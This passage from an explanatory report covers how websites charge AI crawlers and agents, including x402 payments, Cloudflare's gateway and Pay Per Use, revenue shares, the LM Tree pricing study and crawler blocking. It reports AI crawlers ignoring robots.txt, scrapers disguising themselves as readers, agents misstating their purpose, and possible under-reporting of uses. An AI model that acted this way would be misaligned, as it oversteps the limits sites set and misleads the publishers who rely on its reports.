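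An RSL licence can name a pay-per-crawl service, such as Cloudflare's or TollBit's, as the place to pay, and that service can block crawlers and collect the money. RSL therefore competes less with these services than its payment terms suggest.

### Paying without an account

Cloudflare and TollBit both require the buyer to register first. That is reasonable for a company that will fetch millions of pages, but awkward for an AI agent that finds a useful database and needs one record from it. The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created, lets the agent pay immediately, without registering.

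The payment is usually in a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer aims to keep its value at one dollar. Owners hold stablecoins in a wallet, which is software that controls the keys needed to spend them, and a shared ledger called a blockchain records each transfer. VAR/LOG/CZ's *Cloudflare Monetization Gateway* (2026), a Czech developer's account of Cloudflare's x402 service, goes through the steps:

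1. The agent requests the record in the usual way.
2. Cloudflare replies with a 402 and a `PAYMENT-REQUIRED` header, which gives the price, the currency and the seller's wallet.
3. The agent signs an authorization for that payment and sends the request again with the authorization in a `PAYMENT-SIGNATURE` header.
4. Cloudflare checks the authorization and passes the request to the seller's server.
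5. The server produces the record, the payment goes through, and the agent gets what it asked for.

A service called a facilitator checks the signed payment and submits it to the blockchain. According to Cloudflare's developer documentation, the facilitator never holds the money, which goes straight from the buyer's wallet to the seller's. The seller doesn't need to know who the buyer is, because a valid payment is enough to grant access.

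Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway builds on x402. Cloudflare opened a waiting list on 1 July 2026 for customers who wanted to charge for web pages, datasets or software tools (*Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, 2026), and a closed beta followed on 30 September. Sellers can charge between a tenth of a cent and $100 per request. They can charge only verified bots and let people in for free, or charge everyone who visits an address. VAR/LOG/CZ reports that buyers and sellers must both be based in the United States for now.

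The gateway is mainly for selling things other than news articles. The first users named in Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) are the company's own service for running AI models, the search provider Ceramic.ai, and Stocktwits, which sells data on investors' moods. Another early user, API2PDF, converts documents to PDF. Cloudflare says API2PDF had been losing more than half of its prospective customers when it asked them to register and enter a card. These businesses sell something that the buyer needs anew each time, whereas an AI company can reuse an article after fetching it once. For articles, Cloudflare recommends a separate beta, Pay Per Use, in which AI companies report and pay for each use.

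Like Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has adopted x402, and it lets publishers charge bots through its content delivery network, according to InfoQ (2026). In April 2026 the protocol moved to a foundation whose members include AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic. InfoQ also repeats Coinbase's count of more than 169 million x402 payments in the first year, from 590,000 buyers to 100,000 sellers. That shows the system works at scale, but the count covers payments for anything and doesn't show how many were for web pages or what they were worth.

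The systems compare as follows:

| System | Who sets the terms | Who collects | What a buyer must do first | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Per Crawl | The site | Cloudflare | Register, verify its crawler and connect Stripe | Closed beta |
| TollBit | The site | TollBit | Register and obtain a token | Live |
| RSL 1.0 | The site, in a licence file | Whoever the licence names | Read the licence and meet its terms | Published standard, in use |
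| x402 | The seller | The seller, directly | Hold funds in a wallet and be able to sign payments | Live |
| Monetization Gateway | The seller | The seller, with payments over x402 | Same as x402, and be based in the US | Closed beta |

Cloudflare has also announced wallets that would let AI agents pay over x402 within limits their owners set, but it still describes them as a future product.

### Why tiny payments failed before

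People have been trying to sell web content for pennies since the 1990s. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation designed a system called Millicent for payments of a fraction of a cent, and the company DigiCash offered electronic cash that kept the buyer anonymous. Neither caught on, and DigiCash went bankrupt in 1998. In 2014 the Dutch company Blendle began selling single newspaper articles, with a refund for readers who didn't like what they had bought. Five years later it replaced single sales with a subscription.

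One obstacle was the cost of collecting the money. Stripe's standard US charge for a card payment is 2.9% plus 30 cents, according to stock3's *Why Cloudflare Is Betting on Stablecoins for Agentic Payments*. On a one-cent article, the fee would be about thirty times the price.

To get around this, a company can add up many small purchases and charge for them together, which makes the fee on the same $10 59 cents. Pay Per Crawl does this, and Blendle did it with prepaid accounts. A company can also use a cheaper payment method. According to Ledger Insights' *Cloudflare unveils stablecoin solution for AI agent payments*, stablecoins make payments below one cent viable because the money moves directly between buyer and seller without a card company's fee.

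Blendle had largely solved the fee problem and still couldn't make single sales work, so fees can't have been the only obstacle. The computer scientist Nick Szabo had identified another in a 1999 essay, *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs*. Before paying five cents for an article, a reader has to judge whether it's worth that much without having read it. That small effort may bother her more than losing the money, and she has to repeat it for every article. She would make the decision only once if she subscribed, and wouldn't have to make it at all if advertising paid for the article.

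Software does more to reduce the effort of approving each payment than to reduce the fees. An agent's owner can set a rule once, such as "pay up to five cents a page and $2 for the whole task", and the agent can apply it to hundreds of pages without asking anyone. Cloudflare emphasizes this in its case for the gateway. I think the argument is sound for agents working on a task, but it is weaker for training crawlers. The companies that run those crawlers could always have paid by contract, as some do, and never needed a person to approve each page, so convenient payment mainly removes an excuse for not paying.

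The agent's owner also has to set the rule. A 402 reply gives the price of a page but not its quality, so the agent, like the reader, can't judge the page before paying for it. The owner lets the agent decide what to buy, and can tell only from the results whether five cents was a sensible limit.

### What payment software leaves unsolved

Transaction fees still matter for the lowest-priced requests. InfoQ quotes Coinbase's description of x402's transaction costs as "less than a fraction of a cent", which is too vague to show how much of a small payment they would take up. A fee of a twentieth of a cent, for example, would be 5% of a one-cent payment but half of a payment at the gateway's minimum price. Cloudflare would add its own charge, for which VAR/LOG/CZ found no published figure.

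Refunds are harder for pages than for most goods, because a crawler can't give back what it has copied. Pay Per Crawl doesn't charge for a request that ends in an error code. But a server can send code 200 with an empty page, or with the first paragraph of an article and an invitation to subscribe, and the crawler would pay in full. Stablecoin payments also have no chargebacks, in which a card company takes money back from a seller after a complaint. Cloudflare presents this as an advantage, which it is for sellers. But its *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* proposes a version of x402 that settles later, more like a monthly bill, to leave time for disputes and to combine many charges into one payment.

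Buyers also need a firm limit on spending. Pay Per Crawl charges again every time a crawler fetches the same page, and Cloudflare leaves the operator to set and enforce a budget. Without a limit, a busy crawler could run up a very large bill in a day. Some sites generate endless pages by accident, such as a calendar that always links to the next month, and a dishonest seller could do this on purpose.

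Tax depends on who the seller is and often on where the buyer is. A merchant of record normally works out the sales tax, which is one reason small sellers like the arrangement. With x402, the buyer pays the seller directly, and the seller may know only the buyer's wallet address. VAR/LOG/CZ expects stablecoin payments to cause legal and accounting complications for many companies.

Anonymous payment also limits what a site can sell. A publisher that wants to charge more for training than for a single answer has to know how the buyer will use the page, and a payment from an unknown wallet doesn't show that. The Monetization Gateway will let sellers require a Web Bot Auth signature with payment. The signature can identify the company but not how it will use the page, and requiring one brings back some of the setup that x402 lets buyers avoid.

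## What is metered, and how the price is set

Most of the payment systems described so far charge for each fetch, which a site's server can detect. But an AI company gets most of a page's value later, when it uses the text, and the number of fetches is a poor guide to the number of uses.

Suppose two answer engines want the same newspaper article. Engine A fetches it once, keeps a copy and uses the copy in 2,000 answers. Engine B fetches it 500 times, perhaps to check for changes, and uses it in three answers. The newspaper could charge one cent per fetch or a fifth of a cent per use:

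| | Fetches | Answers using the article | Bill at $0.01 per fetch | Bill at $0.002 per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine A | 1 | 2,000 | $0.01 | $4.00 |
| Engine B | 500 | 3 | $5.00 | $0.006 |

B pays 500 times as much as A if the newspaper charges per fetch, but A pays almost 700 times as much as B if it charges per use. B put far more load on the newspaper's server, so charging per fetch is a reasonable way to recover costs. Charging per use makes more sense as a royalty, since A's answers may have replaced up to 2,000 visits to the newspaper's site. The newspaper could charge for both, though the bandwidth that B used would add less than a cent.

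### A charge for each fetch

Both the publisher and the AI company can count fetches. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes a guide from Prebid, an organisation whose open-source software runs auctions for advertising space. The guide notes that a publisher can check every charge against its own server logs, without relying on a report from the AI company.

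An AI company that pays per crawl risks buying junk, while the publisher risks selling something valuable for almost nothing. Davies's *AI payouts may be entering a new era* reports that one crawl might feed 10,000 or even 50,000 queries, according to a 2025 estimate by Anthony Katsur, who runs the IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising. Katsur added that crawlers do come back, but not often enough to bring a publisher meaningful revenue.

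An AI company can lower its bill by keeping copies for longer or sharing one copy among all its products. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that sells advertising for publishers, told Davies that he expected crawl fees mostly to make AI companies crawl "far less". That would help a site with overloaded servers, but it wouldn't pay for any writing. Publishers could also raise the bill by spreading one story over ten pages, or by changing the date on an old page so that it looks new and the AI company pays for it again.

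### A charge for each use

Cloudflare now makes much the same criticism of its own product. On 1 July 2026, a year after Pay Per Crawl launched, Conroy called crawling "a crude measure of value" and announced that the company was starting to turn the service into Pay Per Use. Its first step was to run experiments with two AI search companies.

Ceramic.ai pays publishers who opt in when their content appears in its search results. It also reports which queries led to their pages, which passage appeared and how high it ranked. With You.com, an AI agent pays for a particular piece of premium content when it needs it, with no commitment beforehand. You.com's arrangement is closer to a charge per fetch, although Cloudflare presents both as steps toward paying for use. Buyer and seller can both record each purchase. If the agent keeps the article for later, the publisher has the same problem as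 with engine A.

Appearing in search results also differs from being cited in an answer. Conroy expects agents to search dozens of times to answer a single question. If an agent runs 30 searches that each return ten pages, and cites three of those pages in its answer, a charge per search result produces 300 payments and a charge per citation produces three. To give the same bill, the price per result would have to be a hundredth of the price per citation. Charging per result also makes the search company pay for pages that nobody reads. If the charge is per citation, a publisher gets nothing when the agent reads its page but doesn't cite it.

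The IAB Tech Lab's proposed Content Monetization Protocol would pay a publisher every time its story informs an answer, according to AdExchanger's *Will AI Companies Pay Publishers?* A story can inform an answer without being cited. For example, an agent might read an article on pensions, use it to avoid a mistake, and cite only the government website it read next. The publisher would then have a hard time proving that its article had improved the answer.

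Charging by use instead of by crawl may also give AI companies more control over the price. A site using Pay Per Crawl sets its own price. In the Ceramic.ai and You.com experiments, the AI companies bring their own payment models, which Cloudflare offers to its customers. The trade site PPC Land noted in July that neither arrangement came with a published price. A site can decline to take part, but a small one is unlikely to negotiate better terms.

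### The audit problem

Pay Per Use entered beta on 30 September 2026. Cloudflare sends the bills and pays the publishers, according to its *Pay Per Use* (2026), but the amounts depend on uses "that buyers report" (Southern, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*, 2026).

If engine A reports 1,500 uses of the newspaper's article instead of 2,000, it owes $3 instead of $4. The newspaper's logs show one fetch either way. Cloudflare can watch traffic between the crawler and the site, so it can count fetches, but it can't see how A uses the stored copy on its own computers. A could also undercount without being dishonest. Its engineers might forget to count answers from a second product that shares the copy, or its lawyers might decide that only a cited page counts as used.

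A publisher can run some checks from outside. For example, if it asks the engine 1,000 questions about the subjects it covers and 50 of the answers cite it, it can estimate its share of such answers at about 5%. To work out what it's owed, the publisher also needs to know how many such questions real users asked, and only the engine's operator has that number. Test questions also miss any use without a citation.

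A better check is a contract that lets an outside accountant inspect the AI company's records, as some authors' and musicians' royalty contracts do. But a $20,000 audit would not be worth paying for to check a $200 payment. Small sites would need a shared audit, which Cloudflare or a collective could run if AI companies agreed to open their records.

Another approach is to return the metering to the publisher. In the summer of 2025, TollBit began letting publishers charge per query through NLWeb, a Microsoft protocol that lets websites answer questions from software. The site can count the questions because it receives each one, and it doesn't have to hand over its whole archive in advance. But the engine has to consult outside sites while its user waits, and it could still store and reuse the replies.

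Charging for use also invites fraud by publishers. At a fifth of a cent per use, a publisher could run a program that asked 100,000 questions about its own article and collect $200, making a profit if the questions cost less than that to ask. Advertising networks have spent decades fighting fake clicks for the same reason, and answer engines would need similar defences.

### A share of the revenue

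An AI company can offer publishers a share of its revenue instead of a set price per use. ProRata.ai, which runs a search engine called Gist, offered publishers half of its revenue from advertising and subscriptions, according to Digiday's *The pros and cons of different AI revenue models for publishers*. Its software estimates which sources the material in each answer came from and divides the publishers' half accordingly.

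Suppose such a company earns $100,000 in a month from a million answers and divides the publishers' $50,000 equally among the answers. That comes to five cents per answer, so an article that contributed 40% of one would earn two cents. If the same million answers brought in only $10,000, the article would earn a fifth of a cent for the same contribution. The publisher therefore takes on the AI company's business risk. It can gain if the company grows, but one publishing executive told Digiday in 2025 that the revenue shares so far were "totally fictional".

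The AI company counts both the uses and the money. According to Rijo's account of the Prebid guide, an AI product divides its revenue using its own measure of what each publisher contributed. The revenue can be as hard to check as the uses. If a company includes its answer engine in a subscription that also covers email and office software, someone has to decide how much of the fee to credit to the answers. Perplexity's scheme, introduced in 2024, shared up to 25% of the revenue from an advertisement shown with an answer that cited the publisher, so an answer without an advertisement earned the publisher nothing.

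A newer scheme licenses the work of many publishers collectively. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first company to license content for AI search through the Internet Licensing Collective. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) compares the collective to Spotify, which puts part of its revenue into a pool and divides most of it by share of listening. In a pool like that, one publisher's payment depends on everyone else's usage. A publisher with 1% of the uses would get $500 of a $50,000 pool, but if other publishers' pages doubled the total number of uses, the same articles would earn $250. A company that filled the pool with machine-written pages would take money from the other members, so members have a strong interest in who is admitted.

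In Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace, announced in February 2026, publishers set the terms, AI companies license content for use in their answers, and payment depends on use. Microsoft both runs the marketplace and buys content through it for its own assistant, Copilot. Google also has a payment pilot. *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models* (Southern, 2026) reports that the three companies' schemes differ in how they pay, how much control site owners keep and what the owners get to see.

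### A lump sum

Under a lump-sum licence, the AI company pays a fixed amount for broad access over some period, so nobody has to count uses. The largest known example is OpenAI's agreement with the newspaper group News Corp, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services. Most deals are much smaller. Digiday reported in 2025 that publishers were getting between $1 million and $5 million a year.

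Both sides are betting on how much the AI company will use the content. At the example's price of $0.002 per use, $50 million a year would pay for 25 billion uses. The deal favors OpenAI if its products draw on News Corp's articles more often than that, and News Corp if they do so less often. OpenAI is much better placed to know the actual number, which should help it when the contract comes up for renewal. It could also collect the whole archive in the first year and then lose interest in renewing. A publisher with a guaranteed income, meanwhile, could let the quality of new articles slip.

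Any charge per fetch or per use gives an AI company a reason to answer from a worse source to save a fraction of a cent. A lump sum avoids this because, once the company has paid, using another article costs it nothing extra.

Negotiating is slow and expensive. Danielle Coffey, who heads the publishers' association News/Media Alliance, told Digiday that many members might not have six to nine months to spend negotiating with each AI company. A site that might earn $3,000 a year can't pay a lawyer to negotiate for it, and an AI company won't assign staff to a deal that small. Automatic charges have faults, but they don't require individual negotiations.

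### Why training is harder to meter

When an answer engine looks something up, it puts text from the pages it found into the model's input. The operator can log those pages to get at least a rough count of uses.

Training leaves no list of the pages that contributed to an answer. A model consists of a huge number of numerical settings. Training on a page changes many of them very slightly, and billions of other pages change the same settings. When the finished model explains how vaccines work, nothing in its output identifies the pages it learned this from.

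In principle, the company could measure a page's contribution by retraining the model without it and comparing the two models. But this would take a whole training run for every page, and random differences between runs would usually hide the effect of one page. Statistical estimates take less computation, but even a perfect measurement would undervalue duplicated pages. Suppose 300 newspapers print the same agency report. Removing any one copy changes nothing, because the model can learn from the other 299, so each copy's measured contribution is zero. These contributions add up to zero, even though removing all 300 copies might leave the model unable to answer questions about the event.

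That leaves cruder units for training. A publisher can charge for the fetch, but then it gets paid once even if the AI company uses the text to train five models. It can instead charge for each training run, but only the company knows how many runs there were. A fixed fee avoids both problems, which is probably one reason lump sums have been common in training deals.

Even so, what crawlers collect suggests that training and retrieval call for different prices. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (Archer, Ghili and Haghpanah, 2026) examines 30 days of crawler traffic at HardwareLuxx, a German computer hardware review site. OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, made 85% of its requests for short news items. These items made up 82% of the articles in the study, so GPTBot's requests were roughly what we would expect from a crawler that collected everything. OpenAI's search crawler made 73% of its requests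 for long reviews, so the company apparently had different reasons for using the site in training and in search.

### Finding the right price

Sending another copy of an article costs almost nothing, so the publisher's costs are little help in setting the royalty. The best price depends on what buyers would pay, and buyers have no reason to reveal that truthfully. Search advertising gets around this with auctions, but an auction needs something scarce to bid for, such as the one advertising slot at the top of a page. Articles are not scarce in this way because, as Archer and colleagues point out, any number of crawlers can copy the same one.

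The publisher has to name a price and see who accepts. If 60% of requests go ahead at 3 cents, 30% at 9 cents and 5% at 27 cents, the publisher earns an average of 1.8, 2.7 or 1.35 cents per request, respectively. Nine cents is the best of the three, even though most requests don't go ahead at that price.

That works for articles of similar value. A site with thousands of articles would do better with several prices, but it doesn't know which articles belong together. Archer and colleagues, who work at Yale, built a pricing program called the LM Tree to find groups and prices at the same time. It works as follows:

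1. The program starts with the broad groups the site already has, which at HardwareLuxx are reviews and news.
2. It offers articles from a group at a range of prices, each a fixed multiple of the one before, and records only whether the buyer accepts. It keeps the price that earns the most per request.
3. It gives a language model some articles that sold at the higher prices and some that sold at the lower ones, and asks what in the text distinguishes them. The answer might be that the expensive ones mention a high-end graphics card.
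4. A language model then checks every article in the group for that feature, and the program divides the group in two.
5. The program tries out prices again in each half, this time around the old group's best price. It keeps the division only if the halves end up with different prices.
6. It repeats the process on the new groups until it finds no useful division or reaches a set limit.

The evidence in step 3 is noisy because an article that buyers would take at a high price also sells at a low one, so some valuable articles end up in the low-price sample. The language model has to find a pattern despite this noise, and the price trials in step 5 are meant to remove patterns that don't matter for revenue.

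Once the program has sorted the articles, quoting a price takes only a lookup, with no language model involved. A publisher could connect such a program to the dynamic pricing that Cloudflare (2026) added to Pay Per Crawl in June.

### How well the LM Tree did

Archer and colleagues tested the program on 8,939 HardwareLuxx articles. It learned prices on 7,210 of them, and the researchers measured revenue on the other 1,729, with nine simulated requests for each article.

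HardwareLuxx wasn't charging crawlers, so there were no real sales to learn from. Archer and colleagues assumed that a buyer would pay, per request, 0.4 cents for each time AI crawlers had fetched the article during the 30 days. The median article, with five fetches, was worth about two cents per request. The program did not have access to these values, only to the text, the label "review" or "news", and the record of acceptances and refusals.

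They compared it with three simpler ways of setting prices:

| Method | Prices it settled on | Revenue on test articles |
|---|---|---|
| One price for everything | 5.5 cents | $160 |
| One price each for news and reviews | 2.8 and 26.3 cents | $179 |
| One price for each of the site's eight editorial categories | 2.8 to 26.3 cents | $189 |
| LM Tree | 1.9 or 2.3 cents for news, 8.1 or 14.8 cents for reviews | $264 |

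The LM Tree used only four prices and earned 65% more than a single price and 40% more than pricing by the site's own categories. Reviews that mentioned high-end graphics cards cost more than other reviews, and news about products worth at least $1,000 cost slightly more than other news. These groups span the site's categories, which sort articles by subject.

A seller who maximizes revenue may give up many sales. At the single price of 5.5 cents, earning $160 takes about 2,900 sales, so fewer than one in five of the 15,561 test requests went through. Nearly all the other buyers would have paid something, and serving them would have cost almost nothing. If the test articles were typical of the site, a seller who knew what each buyer would pay could have collected about $550, roughly twice what the LM Tree earned.

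Some of the LM Tree's gain over the simpler methods probably comes from a longer price search rather than better grouping of articles. Reviews were priced at 26.3 cents as one group, but at 14.8 and 8.1 cents after the LM Tree split them in two. If revenue rises to a single peak as the price goes up and then falls, the best price for the whole group must lie between the best prices for its halves. Here the price for the whole group is well above both, and the news prices show the same pattern. The first round of trials probably used widely spaced prices and missed the best one, and the LM Tree then had a second round. Giving the simpler methods a second round of trials would show how much of the gain comes from the longer search.

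The assumed values are a bigger weakness, because the test depends on fetches being a good measure of value, and Cloudflare found that many fetches only collect an unchanged page again. By the study's formula, engine B's 500 fetches would make the newspaper's article worth $2 per request, while engine A's single fetch would make it worth 0.4 cents. The choice of 0.4 cents hardly matters for the percentages, because doubling every buyer's value would roughly double every method's revenue. Archer and colleagues defend the formula partly because it creates a realistic pattern for the program to discover, in which category explains some of the variation and the text explains more. That is a fair reason to use it for testing the program, but it doesn't show what revenue a publisher should expect.

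The simulation also treats all nine requests for an article as separate sales. An engine that kept a copy could buy the article once and answer all nine, which would cut the revenue from that article by almost 90%. The rules will also need updating, since the one for reviews checks for Nvidia's RTX 30 series, which first went on sale in 2020, or an equivalent.

OpenAI's two crawlers behave differently, which suggests that a publisher could earn more by also basing its price on who is requesting the content. Archer and colleagues left this for later work. Southern reports that sites may charge agents less if the agents explain why they are visiting, which would let a publisher set different prices for a student's assistant and a bank's. But if students' agents paid less, operators of other agents would have an incentive to pass them off as students' agents.

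Besides lying about their purpose, large buyers could push prices down by refusing to pay high ones. Huawei's PetalBot and OpenAI's GPTBot made 91% of the requests that HardwareLuxx received from the five crawlers listed in the study. If a company that size refused every high price for a few weeks, the LM Tree would estimate a low value for the articles and reduce its prices. The simulated buyers never do this, because they accept any price below the value they are assumed to place on an article. When they refuse a price, they go without the article. A real crawler might get it anyway by disguising itself as a reader or finding a copy on another site, and the more easily it can do that, the less the publisher can charge.

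## Whether a site can keep out crawlers that do not pay

The most a site can charge an AI company for a page is roughly what it would cost the company to get it without paying the site. That cost includes technical expenses, such as the fee of a scraping service that can get past the site's defences, and legal risk. Suppose a scraping service delivers the page for 0.2 cents, and the AI company thinks there's a 1% chance that a court will later make it pay a dollar for the copy. Taking the page then costs 1.2 cents on average, so the company would accept a price of one cent but refuse a price of two. If any crawler could fetch the page unhindered and the law clearly allowed it, the company would have no financial reason to pay.

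### Requests that go against robots.txt

A line in robots.txt is the easiest way to tell a crawler to stay out, but obeying it is voluntary. TollBit counts how many AI bot requests on its publishers' sites go to pages that robots.txt disallows for that bot.

| Quarter | Share of AI bot requests that went against robots.txt |
|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 3.3% |
| Q1 2025 | 12.9% |
| Q2 2025 | 13.3% |
| Q4 2025 | 30% |

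In March 2025, TollBit counted more than 26 million such requests. TollBit covered the second half of 2025 in a single report, and the 30% figure for the last quarter comes from Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*.

In the first half of 2026, about 15% of the AI page fetchers that TollBit identified on European sites reached pages those sites had put off limits, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. This figure covers only one kind of bot on one continent, while the 30% was a share of all AI requests, so the lower figure doesn't show that bots began following sites' rules more often.

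TollBit sells a bot paywall as the remedy for crawlers that ignore robots.txt, so it benefits when publishers find these numbers alarming. The share of requests that violate robots.txt can also rise without any bot behaving worse. For example, if a bot never reads robots.txt and makes one request to each of 100 sites, its share rises from 3% to 30% when the number of those sites that disallow it rises from three to 30. New disallow rules probably don't explain much of the jump in early 2025, because TollBit found that most of its publishers had already disallowed the best-known bots by then.

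A change in the mix of bots probably explains part of the later rise. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, training crawls fell by around 15% while real-time fetches for users rose by around 33%. Some operators don't apply robots.txt to those fetches. According to Digiday's account of the TollBit data, 42% of fourth-quarter scrapes by ChatGPT-User, which opens pages for people using ChatGPT, took content from sites that had disallowed it.

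TollBit's count also leaves out scrapers that pass as human visitors, so the true share could be higher.

Researchers with nothing to sell have reached similar conclusions about robots.txt. The Engelberg Center, a research centre at New York University, surveyed organisations that run online collections and found that the file was not an effective way to stop bots from overwhelming them. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) reports that Kim and colleagues ran controlled experiments in 2025 and found that bots complied less as the instructions became stricter, and that some kinds of AI crawler rarely checked the file at all.

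### Fetches that a person asked for

Some of the companies that TollBit counts as breaking robots.txt rules don't accept that the rules apply. OpenAI says robots.txt may not cover ChatGPT-User because a person's question triggers each visit. In December 2025, it removed its promise that ChatGPT-User would comply, and in March 2026 Google announced that its new Google-Agent would generally ignore the file for the same reason (PPC Land, 2026). Perplexity takes the same view of its own fetcher. Anthropic disagrees and says that all three of its bots follow robots.txt, including the one that fetches pages for users.

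OpenAI's argument is reasonable. An assistant that opens one page because its user asked about it is acting much like a web browser, and nobody expects a browser to consult robots.txt before it opens a page. But the site published the page for people to look at. If the assistant reads the article and passes on two sentences, its user sees neither the advertisements nor the subscription offer.

The argument also assumes that each fetch serves the person who asked for it, but a 2025 experiment by TollBit suggests that this isn't always true. TollBit put up web pages showing a code that changed every second, then used different accounts to ask chatbots for the latest code. The code in each answer showed when the chatbot had last fetched the page. ChatGPT kept a copy for about 30 minutes and used it to answer other people too. Claude was still giving everyone the same code when the test ended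 after 16 days. Gemini kept a separate copy for each account and replaced it after about 15 minutes. An assistant that stores a page and uses it to answer other people acts more like a search engine than a browser. This behavior may have changed since 2025.

OpenAI follows robots.txt for OAI-SearchBot, which determines whether a site can appear in ChatGPT's search answers. A site that disallows both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User disappears from those answers, but ChatGPT may still open its pages when a user asks about them.

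Low counts for other fetchers don't necessarily mean that they comply with sites' rules. PPC Land points out that a bot can only break a rule if a site has set one, and only 9% of European sites in TollBit's data disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America.

### Refusing to send the page

A site can go beyond asking crawlers to stay away by having its server or content delivery network refuse to send the page, as happens with a 402 reply.

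Blocking has had some effect on crawlers that identify themselves. In 2025 Cloudflare reported that GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, was reaching 28.97% of the websites it measured, down from 35.46% a year earlier, as more customers blocked it.

Crawlers that don't identify themselves are harder to stop, and most sites hardly try. DataDome, a company that sells protection against bots, tested 21,491 popular websites with ten kinds of bot. All ten got into 65.3% of the sites, and only 2.4% of the sites had full protection, according to *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026). Not all the test bots imitated AI crawlers, and a shop or a company's brochure site may have little reason to block bots. Still, a site that lets in every test bot has no way to charge a scraper that doesn't identify itself.

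TollBit's chief executive, Toshit Panigrahi, told Digiday that publishers are at a structural disadvantage because most can afford only one security provider, while AI companies can switch among dozens of scraping tools. He sells publishers a defence, but he is right about the disadvantage, because a scraper needs only one method that works and the site has to block every method without blocking its readers.

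If only crawlers that identify themselves have to pay, their operators have a reason to stop identifying them. An AI company that signs its requests pays the newspaper a cent for an article, while a competitor whose scraper passes as a reader pays it nothing. Cloudflare hopes to outweigh this incentive with a penalty. *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker) warns that a bot that abuses a site's stated terms will lose its "Verified" status, and with it access to sites across Cloudflare's network. That should worry a large company that needs reliable access to the whole web and has a reputation to protect, but it won't worry a scraping service that never had the status.

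### Crawlers that serve both search and training

The hardest crawlers for a site to charge are mixed-purpose crawlers, which identify themselves but gather pages both for a search index and for training AI. Examples are Googlebot, Microsoft's Bingbot and Apple's Applebot. A site that blocks one to keep its pages out of AI training also loses the search listing. Weiss and colleagues report that mixed-purpose crawlers made up more than 36% of the crawler activity that Cloudflare could classify by purpose in June 2026.

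On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. The block covered bots that only collected training data, so it stopped GPTBot but not Googlebot, which also crawls for search. Customers kept their search traffic, but Google could still collect for free the content that OpenAI was supposed to pay for.

Google says publishers already have a separate control, Google-Extended. TollBit lists it as a bot, but it is only a name that a site can put in robots.txt, and Googlebot still fetches the pages. Google promises not to train future Gemini models on pages from sites that opt out this way, and says that opting out doesn't affect their place in search.

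Google-Extended doesn't cover AI Overviews, however, because Google treats these summaries as part of search. In 2025, TollBit explained that publishers could keep their pages out of the summaries only by blocking Google from showing preview text or by leaving Google search. Either step would lose them readers. Eli Collins, an executive at Google DeepMind, testified in an antitrust case in May 2025 that Google's search division could train its own AI on pages whose owners had used the opt-out.

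On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare announced a much tougher plan. It would sort crawlers by purpose (search, training or acting as someone's agent) and apply the strictest applicable rule to any crawler with more than one. From 15 September, a site that blocked training would therefore also block Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot, unless its owner had opted out. Lee and Becker argued that companies should run a separate crawler for each purpose, because combining purposes in one crawler gives established search engines an unfair advantage and gives newcomers a reason to be evasive. New sites would also block training crawlers and agents by default on pages with advertisements, which their owners presumably wanted people to see.

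The plan would have put pressure on Google, but it would have harmed Cloudflare's customers. A small shop that had clicked "Block AI bots" and then missed the warnings could have disappeared from Google's search results.

Cloudflare softened it before the deadline. On 21 August the company introduced an option that let cooperating mixed-purpose crawlers keep indexing a site that refused training, and PPC Land reports its reason, which was that those crawlers let site owners check directly how their data is used. On 15 September it added the option to its controls under the name "Disallow AI Training". Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, sets out the four choices that site owners now have:

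| Setting for training | Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot | Training-only crawlers, such as GPTBot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Let in | Let in |
| Disallow AI Training | Let in, with a request in robots.txt not to train on the pages | Blocked |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked everywhere | Blocked everywhere |

About 17% of sites on Cloudflare had blocked training, and Cloudflare turned those blocks into the new robots.txt request. Fewer than 1% had chosen to refuse search. The strict setting now stops Googlebot, which Cloudflare's older block never did, but an owner has to choose it, and the site will then lose its Google listing.

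Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) calls crawlers that qualify for the gentler treatment "Accountable" and presents the arrangement as a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Rijo notes that Cloudflare blocks GPTBot, while the three mixed-purpose crawlers still receive the page and their operators decide whether to honour the request. Microsoft plans to start supporting the new instruction in early 2027. Until then, Bingbot still receives pages from a site that chooses "Disallow AI Training", and Microsoft has no system for following the site's request.

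The request also applies only to training, so it does not stop Google from quoting or summarising the site's pages in search results. Many publishers blame those summaries for their lost visits.

A site can credibly threaten to withhold its pages from OpenAI unless it pays, because refusing OpenAI loses the site few visits. Hardly any publisher could carry out the same threat against Google, because most referrals still come from its search engine, so sites can't make Google pay.

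### What blocking did to news sites' traffic

Blocking AI crawlers might harm a site even if it still allows search crawlers. Zhao and Berman tested this with 30 large news sites, including CNN, the *New York Times* and ESPN. Of these, 24 eventually used robots.txt to disallow at least one AI crawler. Zhao and Berman found the date of each block in archived copies of the file.

Because news traffic rises and falls for many reasons, Zhao and Berman used a method called difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of blocking. Suppose a site's visits fall by 10% after it blocks, while visits to sites that haven't blocked fall by 3% over the same weeks. The method attributes the extra fall of about 7% to blocking. This is right only if traffic to the two groups would have followed the same trend without blocking, which nobody can observe directly. They did find that the two groups had followed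 the same trend in the weeks before each block.

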